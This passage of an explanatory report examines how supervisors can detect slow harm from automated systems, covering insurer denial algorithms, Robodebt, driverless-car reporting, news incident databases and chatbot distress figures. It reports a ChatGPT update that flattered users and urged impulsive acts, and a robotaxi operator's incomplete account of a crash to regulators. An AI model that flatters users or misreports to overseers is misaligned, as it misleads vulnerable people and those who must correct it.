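The override rate is 2% in every row, but 90 times as many errors stand in the last two as in the first. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the developer has improved the tool or that managers have tightened the target. (Bank examiners face the same difficulty with lending overrides, as do regulators who count how often safety drivers take over from driverless cars.)

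naviHealth's target is not even an override rate, because it applies to total days. If five patients stay four days longer than predicted and five leave four days early, the total matches the prediction exactly, although all ten stays differed from it. A case manager could also offset one patient's justified extension by sending another patient home sooner. A supervisor would need the predicted and actual days for each patient, the case manager's recommendation, and the doctor's decision.

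A high override rate also has several explanations. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred their own forecasts, even when the algorithm's were better.

### Checks that separate the explanations

One way to check whether reviewers defer to the tool is to plant test cases in which its advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Only a few of the 27 were in the most experienced group, and a reading test carries no risk to patients,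 so the exact figures may not apply to insurers. But the experiment is good evidence that expertise alone does not prevent deference.

An insurer would not need many planted cases. With 20, staff who notice 90% of errors would almost always catch at least 15, while staff who notice 10% would almost never catch more than six. Invented files would work well for naviHealth's doctors, who decide from records, but less well for case managers, who often talk to the patients.

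Planted cases can also help show how a target affects decisions. If staff spot the errors in an anonymous exercise but let similar errors through in their normal work, pressure to meet the target is probably the cause. The supervisor could also compare decisions before and after a target changed, as naviHealth's target did between 2022 and 2023.

Time spent on each case is easier to collect but less informative. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not use AI. A longer time would not prove independent judgment, since a doctor can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the tool, but a sudden fall in the average would justify investigating.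 One naviHealth case manager told STAT that a caseload of 27 patients, recently increased to 40, was too large to do the job properly.

The most direct check is a blind second review, in which clinicians assess a random sample of patients without seeing the prediction or the first decision. In the table, they would disagree with the tool in about 2% of cases if it were accurate and 20% if it were not, so a sample of 100 would usually be enough to distinguish the two. But clinicians also disagree with one another, and if two blind reviewers differ on 15% of patients, a 20% disagreement with the tool is much less alarming. Two reviewers should therefore assess at least some of the same patients, and neither the insurer nor the nursing home should pay the reviewers.

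### What appeals leave unknown

Patients and their doctors choose which denials get a second review by appealing them. In 2024, the latest year with complete national figures, insurers decided nearly 53 million prior-authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions, KFF reports. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, while about 3.6 million denials received no second review.

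The reversal rate was even higher for skilled nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in June 2026, examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to these facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed denials by naviHealth.

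How many denials were wrong? Take a simpler example with 100,000 denials, of which patients appeal 10% and the insurer reverses 80% of those. Suppose that every appeal reaches the right answer. Then 8,000 denials were wrong, 2,000 were right, and nobody has checked the other 90,000. If all of these were right, 8% of denials were wrong. If none were, 98% were wrong. In general:

lowest possible share = share appealed × share of appeals reversed

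highest possible share = lowest possible share + share not appealed

Based on the inspector general's nursing-facility figures, somewhere between 17% and 99% of denials were wrong. Even the lower limit is worrying, since it means insurers reversed at least one denial in six. But the 95% reversal rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the other five were right.

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that insurers reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. Zachary (2026) repeats the allegation in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*. Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that people on social media turned it into a claim that UnitedHealth's AI has a 90% error rate. That conclusion would follow only if the appealed denials were typical of all denials. They probably are not, because doctors have more reason to spend time on cases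 they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or die before the process ends.

A reversal also may not mean that the denial was a mistake. The doctor may have supplied a missing record, or the insurer may have decided that a dispute would cost more than the care. A low reversal rate doesn't show that the denials were correct, since the insurer itself hears the first appeal and may repeat its reasoning. The AHA, which represents US hospitals, notes that some reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences among patients could explain part of that range, as could differences in insurers' willingness to admit errors.

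Counting reversals cannot separate these possibilities, and the count, like a count of incident reports, also depends on how readily people come forward.

Insurers may even learn to avoid appeals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. Using such predictions to recheck doubtful denials would help patients. But if the insurer in the example simply approved the 10,000 requests whose denial would have led to an appeal, it would have no appeals or reversals, and any mistakes among the other 90,000 denials would remain.

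Patients who win an appeal may still not get the care. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth's attempts to end payment for his nursing home, his widow told STAT. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and he lost that appeal. Appeal statistics would count his case as two successes out of three. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis.

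### A random review of unappealed denials

A supervisor can shrink the unknown part by having independent clinicians review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. With 400 cases, the 95% margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 4.9 percentage points

Suppose the reviewers find that 80 of the 400 denials, or 20%, were wrong. Then about 18,000 of the 90,000 unappealed denials were wrong, give or take 3,500. Adding the 8,000 reversed on appeal gives 26,000, or 26% of all denials. Reading 400 files has narrowed the range from 8–98% to about 22–30%.

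That margin covers only sampling error. If 10% of the denials were wrong, and reviewers caught all of those but also judged a tenth of the correct denials to be wrong, they would report 19%. Adding some approved requests to the sample, without telling the reviewers which ones were approved, would help show how strict they are. Tracking a slow increase also takes a larger sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% between one year and the next, the supervisor would need about 1,100 reviews each year.

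The inspector general has already done a review of this kind. In a sample of denials from 2019, its experts found that 13% of prior-authorisation denials and 18% of payment denials were mistaken, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. Patients appealed 7.5% of prior-authorisation denials that year. If insurers reversed four fifths of the appealed denials, as in 2024, appeals overturned about 6% of all prior-authorisation denials. So even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals fixed fewer than half of those that were mistaken. Applying the 80% reversal rate to every denial would also greatly overstate the number of mistakes.

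### What insurers must now publish

A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to post prior-authorisation figures on their websites. The first set, covering 2025, was due by the end of March 2026. KFF analysed 14 insurers with about 71 million members across three kinds of insurance (MedCity News, 2026). In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. These figures cover a different set of insurers and requests from the 2024 national data, so they don't show that denials rose or reversals fell.

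The published totals do not show which services insurers deny. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the years when its denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold, so a supervisor who saw only the total would have had no reason to investigate.

Insurers also do not have to report whether an algorithm contributed to a decision. During the rulemaking, people asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to require details of any AI tools used. CMS replied that the value did not outweigh the extra work for insurers, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports. CMS also declined to require figures for each service, because that much information could overwhelm the public. This is a reasonable objection to publishing every figure, but a weak reason not to send them to a regulator. CMS seemed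 to accept this in August 2024, when it proposed collecting service-level data itself. Nearly two years later, the inspector general was still recommending that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor.

nH Predict most directly concerns decisions about when to stop paying for a stay that has already begun, and neither the inspector general's report nor the Senate's table counts those decisions. In a letter released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) in July, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had issued and how long patients had stayed, on average, before receiving one. They also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice, which would show whether Bent's experience was common.

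Since 2024, CMS has barred insurers from ending payment based on a predicted length of stay alone and has required them to consider the individual patient. But the record looks the same whether a doctor independently agrees with the tool or signs whatever it suggests, so CMS would need checks like those above to enforce the rule.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can lose appeals and still keep a faulty system running. From 2015, the system, which was automated but did not use machine learning, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two seemed to conflict and the recipient did not provide proof such as payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

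The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits while unemployed had an annual income of A$26,000. The system treated this as A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

Complaints surged after the government expanded the scheme in late 2016 and went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to 20,000 a week. That increase would have raised complaints even if the system had been accurate, so the surge alone was ambiguous evidence. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals provided much clearer evidence in March 2017, when one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. His reasoning applied to every debt calculated this way, including those that nobody had appealed. A supervisor can therefore learn more from the reasons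 for a single decision than from a reversal rate.

Few people could read the welfare decisions of the tribunal's first tier because they were not published. The government did not appeal them to the second tier, which generally published its decisions. Instead, the government accepted its losses in individual cases and kept averaging other people's incomes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the scheme in early 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials misled him by withholding government lawyers' 2014 advice that averaging income in this way was not consistent with social security law. They gave him more favourable advice written in January 2017, after his inquiry had started. His report that April criticised the scheme's fairness and its confusing letters but did not question whether the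 debts were lawful. The government then cited the report in the scheme's defence.

The averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on it was invalid. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. If the law had required the department to send the Ombudsman every tribunal decision against it and all its legal advice on the scheme, he would have had Carney's ruling and the 2014 warning before he published his report.

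## Crash reports, miles driven and news databases for driverless cars

Companies that test driverless cars in California must report their collisions and how far they drive to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Australia's Ombudsman, by contrast, had to judge Robodebt from the documents that officials chose to show him. Few AI supervisors receive data on both harmful events and how much the system is used. Researchers have checked a database built from news stories against the California collision reports and found that it reveals very little. But even mandatory reports have missed dangerous driving that happened not to end in a crash.

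### What California and NHTSA collect

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under the rules that applied until 2026, a company testing cars had to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles once a year. It also had to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the automated system switches itself off.

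The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, collects crash reports nationwide. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current version took effect in June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, and can report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

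### Why California dropped disengagement counts

For years, journalists ranked companies by how many miles their cars drove per disengagement. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) repeats the agency's position that the figures are not designed for comparing companies.

Suppose two companies use identical software, and each company's cars meet 100 risky situations in 100,000 miles. One company tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 80 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems imminent, and they take over five times. The second company's takeover rate looks 16 times better, although its testing is more dangerous. Like an insurer's override rate, the takeover rate depends on whether staff feel free to intervene as well as on how good the system is. A company can also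 improve its rate by testing on quiet roads.

Disengagement counts also stop at deployment, when they would matter most. No one can take over in a car without a safety driver, and companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits. A robotaxi service could therefore grow from a hundred cars to thousands without adding to the disengagement figures.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it removed disengagement reporting because the counts included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report other things, which the DMV had listed in February:

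- system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably, during testing with a driver and during deployment
- driverless cars that become immobilised, during testing and deployment
- hard braking during testing, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more
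- miles driven during testing and deployment
- crashes, using NHTSA's criteria
- police notices of traffic violations

Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some of the new rules take effect in stages.

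Hard braking is the most promising addition for detecting a slow decline. The car's sensors measure it, so it doesn't depend on how nervous a safety driver is, and it happens far more often than crashes. Detecting a 50% rise takes about 31 expected events. If a fleet has one injury crash per million miles and one hard-braking event per 10,000 miles, the DMV would need about 31 million miles of crash data but only 310,000 miles of braking data. The measure still needs interpretation, since braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving. The bigger problem is that the DMV's list applied it only to testing, which leaves out the commercial rides where most of the public encounters these cars.

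The system-failure measure leaves more to the company's judgment than a disengagement count does. The industry opposed expanding disengagement reporting and proposed this measure instead, and the DMV agreed. If every component works as designed but the software misjudges a junction and the safety driver grabs the wheel, a disengagement count would include the event. Under the new definition, a company might leave it out, having decided that nothing malfunctioned and the driver was merely being careful. The DMV can ask for details only about incidents it already knows of.

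### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw had ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it themselves. A poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

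On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Under California's current rules, the DMV can still suspend a deployment permit immediately if a manufacturer misrepresents safety information, and with 30 days' notice if it submits incorrect or misleading data. The threat works best when someone else can contradict the company, as another agency did here. A crash on a city street leaves a victim, witnesses and video. But if a company undercounted its hard-braking events by a tenth each month, outsiders would have nothing to compare the figure with unless the DMV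 checked a sample of the cars' raw logs.

### How news databases collect incidents

Most kinds of AI have no mandatory reporting, so researchers and officials often use collections of news stories. Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it describes an incident and group articles about the same event into one entry. By October 2025, the database held about 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports.

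The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles, selects those that seem to describe harm or potential harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event. It can process far more articles than volunteer editors can, but it is more likely to misclassify a story or count one event twice. Both approaches are likely to miss events that no journalist covers.

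### Testing a news database against the official record

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports. The database contained 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 news reports, and had no incidents in 57% of those months. The California DMV's record contained 793 collision reports.

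The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. That is 74 months, but the paper counts 85, and the figures below use its count. Each month, the database gained between zero and four incidents, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports.

The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell in exact proportion. Either count can therefore account for 1.5% of the variation in the other, which is the square of the correlation. With 85 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

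Allowing for reporting delays did not remove the mismatch. Reports came an average of 170 days after the event, but a few very late ones raise that average, and the curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. The researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, with the news two months behind, was 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

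The correlation is low partly because the news data are so sparse. Suppose officials record an average of ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five. Even if journalists covered a random 7% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The two sources also count different things. The news database includes incidents outside California, crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and a navigation app that directed drivers towards a wildfire. A low correlation was therefore likely, but knowing this doesn't help a supervisor who has only the news data.

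The researchers then asked whether the two sources would at least lead to the same broad conclusion. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases of risk, including "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". A simple rule assigned each month to a phase, based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

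kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would give 9.7%, so agreement corrected for chance is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. The rule labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence", a label it never gave the official record, so the sources could not agree in them. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

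They also used an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level of a series shifts. It adds a shift only if doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty, which prevents it from treating every bump as a change:

| Date of shift | Official collision reports | News database |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
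| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The news data therefore showed two of the five official shifts, and even those two matches may be coincidence. All six dates are a multiple of five months apart, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month, leaving about 14 possible dates. If it had picked five dates for one series and three for the other at random, the two series would have shared at least two dates about a quarter of the time.

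News reports can mislead about risk. After Cruise was suspended, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, because its cars were off the road. But the six months after the suspension looked riskier in the news database than the six months before, because journalists were writing about Cruise.

Finally, the researchers divided the news incidents by the miles that companies had reported to the DMV. The result is a rate of incidents covered in the news, not a crash rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would roughly halve it over four years. But the p-value was 0.274, so if there were no real trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep 27% of the time.

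Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that but too weak to establish it. The mileage comes from the old disengagement reports, so it excludes the commercial rides that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, was adding during the period. Including them would probably make the decline steeper. But some of the incidents happened in places whose miles are not counted.

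### Can experts still use the news data?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can recover the official picture from the news, but that people who know the industry could still use it well. To demonstrate this, they set aside Tesla's crashes, because a human was supervising the car, and concentrate on California. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mostly on miles driven. From the remaining reports, they pick out three turning points: a Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked its expansion, and the October 2023 crash that ended that expansion. They think these reports identify two of the most important shifts in the official record.

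Reading the reports is clearly better than counting them, because an expert can see that a company has started operating in a new city or that several crashes have the same cause. But the researchers assume in their demonstration that cars do not become more dangerous per mile, and a supervisor looking for slow harm needs to find out whether they do. If software updates gradually made the cars worse at noticing cyclists, experts who reasoned this way would attribute the extra crashes to extra driving. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning detects changes in deployment but not in underlying risk.

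They also knew the history of Waymo and Cruise and had seen the official record before they began. The June 2022 crash came six months after the nearest shift in that record, so the two match only loosely even with hindsight. A fair test would give news reports to experts who had not seen the official data, ask them to date the changes in risk, and then compare their answers with that data. Without such a test, the claim that experts can succeed where the algorithms failed is plausible but unproven.

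The same paper applies the method to deepfakes, for which no official record exists. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in place of miles driven, and adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". They found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, which remained when they varied the settings.

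That stability shows only that the result doesn't depend on those settings. A tool's popularity among programmers may be a poor guide to how many people use it for fraud, and changing the settings wouldn't reveal that. The researchers link the increase to two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023, more than a year too late to have caused it. There is no official count to check the deepfake estimates against, nor is there one for estimates of how often chatbots respond badly to users at risk of self-harm. This is more typical of AI than the situation with cars, so it is worrying that a similar method did so badly on cars, where it could be checked.

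### The school buses that Waymo's cars passed

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed video from its buses' cameras. It found that Waymo's cars had been illegally passing the buses since the first week of the school year. The district's assistant police chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that its bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents.

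The Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations, or 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA published. In one, a Waymo car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates would solve the problem.

These violations did not have to appear in crash reports because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone. They had the features of a slow-onset harm, since each lasted a few seconds, left no damage and looked to witnesses like one careless mistake. The pattern became visible because the district went back through recordings from bus cameras meant to catch human drivers.

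Waymo updated its software again on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, and the district had documented 23 of them by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry on 23 January, Education Week (2026) reports. Another violation occurred on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

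One of the later cases suggests why a software update was not enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. A count of violations would not distinguish this human error from a fault in the car's perception, but the two need different remedies.

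Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the district's count can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people or, as Waymo claims, better. That comparison requires a harm rate, the number of passes per encounter with a stopped bus. The district's cameras record passes by both human drivers and Waymo's cars. Waymo's logs should contain its cars' encounters, and the bus videos could provide a sample of human drivers' encounters. A supervisor could also use these rates to tell whether an update had worked.

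### Freeway construction zones in November 2026

In the second week of November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

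Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so crash reports would have shown nothing wrong. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may not brake hard or get stuck either, so California's other new measures might not record it unless a police officer sees it and issues a notice. A video of the encounter with the highway patrol spread widely online, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but few construction crews film passing cars.

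The DMV connected the November events with earlier ones. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to correct the fault. The DMV treated the November events as evidence that the correction had failed, a more useful inference than any one event would have supported. Between May and November, the DMV could have asked Waymo for monthly counts of how often its cars entered a closed lane and how many active work zones they passed. Those counts might have shown that the problem persisted before it put workers at risk again.

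### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is its crash rate. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers in similar conditions.

Much of the debate is about the crash rate for human drivers used in this comparison. Waymo must report even minor crashes, whereas people often settle them without calling the police. Waymo's researchers adjust for this using a federal estimate that police records omit about a third of injury crashes. If the records were complete, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

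The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic brakes, and a city might prefer to compare robotaxis with sober professional drivers in new cars. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage over them would shrink to 64%. A fair baseline also has to match the streets and times of day on which Waymo operates. Together, these corrections would erase the advantage only if the human baseline were more than five times too high, which seems unlikely. There is much less evidence on deaths. At the average US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

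Waymo's researchers produced the analysis, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the crash counts. They depend more on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Even if the 82% figure is exactly right, it could hide a recent decline in performance, as New York's pooled hiring audits can. Suppose the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 240 million miles, and their crash rate then doubled for the next 30 million. Over all 270 million miles, they would still have had 80% fewer. To detect the change, a supervisor would need crash counts and miles driven for each quarter, with freeways and city streets reported separately.

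## Signs of distress in chatbot conversations

A chatbot company usually has the full text of every conversation, but no record of what users do outside them. If a user gradually stops seeing friends or taking their medication, the company finds out only if the user mentions it to the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to produce responses that score well on several measures, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main measure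 that had kept flattery in check.

The checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

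OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' unease, and released the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public reaction. After two days of monitoring feedback and usage, the company concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

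User ratings can mislead supervisors looking for this kind of harm, because they can improve as it grows. Suppose ratings rise after 70% of updates that make a model more flattering and after 50% of other updates. A rise would then be 1.4 times as likely after a flattering update as after any other, so a supervisor who found it reassuring would be mistaken. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

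OpenAI now tests for flattery before each release and says it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the ratings are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes. These measures should catch another sudden change, but could still miss a gradual one. Suppose each update makes a model 1 percentage point more likely to agree with a false claim, and the company accepts any increase below 2 points. Ten updates would all pass, and the model would end up 10 points worse. A company can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same earlier version.

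In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. None of the changes it announced measures how users are doing months later.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

Six months after the update, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress:

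| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

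To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, had clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results because these conversations are rare. For example, if 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it reports 0.15%. If a revised detector wrongly flags 0.10% instead, the reported figure rises to 0.18%, a 20% increase with no change in distress. OpenAI did not publish either error rate, and it says future figures may not be comparable with these.

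The 0.15% estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. People may talk to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and the conversation may help them. In the report's identity, the estimate helps measure exposure, not the harm rate.

A weekly share also doesn't show whether crises are brief or lasting. The number of people who show signs of suicidal planning in a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people do so every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the share of users flagged in one month who were flagged again six months later. That figure would also be more useful for detecting slow harm, since growing dependence on a chatbot should keep people in the flagged group for longer.

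Later publications have added little. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) says that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users but does not update the 0.15% figure. If the share stayed the same, it would be 1.35 million people.

Anthropic has a detector that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Claude and displays a banner with crisis helplines when it finds them. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* gives test scores but not how often the banner appears. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a separate test, the model continued real conversations in which an older Claude might have been flattering the user, and it corrected course in 10% of them.

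Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the poor score along with the good ones. But a supervisor who received only one of them could conclude that the model was nearly perfect or badly flawed, depending on which score it was. None of the scores measures what happens to users after release, so they can't show whether harm is growing.

Sharma and colleagues provide the closest thing to a prevalence figure for Claude. They found signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because it counts conversations instead of people and covers more kinds of distress.

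### How Mengesha and colleagues estimated poor responses

Mengesha and colleagues relied on OpenAI's percentages when they estimated how often chatbots respond poorly to US users with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Their harm rate fell from 60% in 2024 (2.4 million of 4 million conversations) to 33% in 2025 (4 million of 12 million). The second rate is 0.56 times the first, a fall of 44%, although total harm grew. (The paper gives this ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the division is upside down.)

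The estimate has three steps:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users, assume that 18% are in the United States, and scale up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. Assume that 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week.
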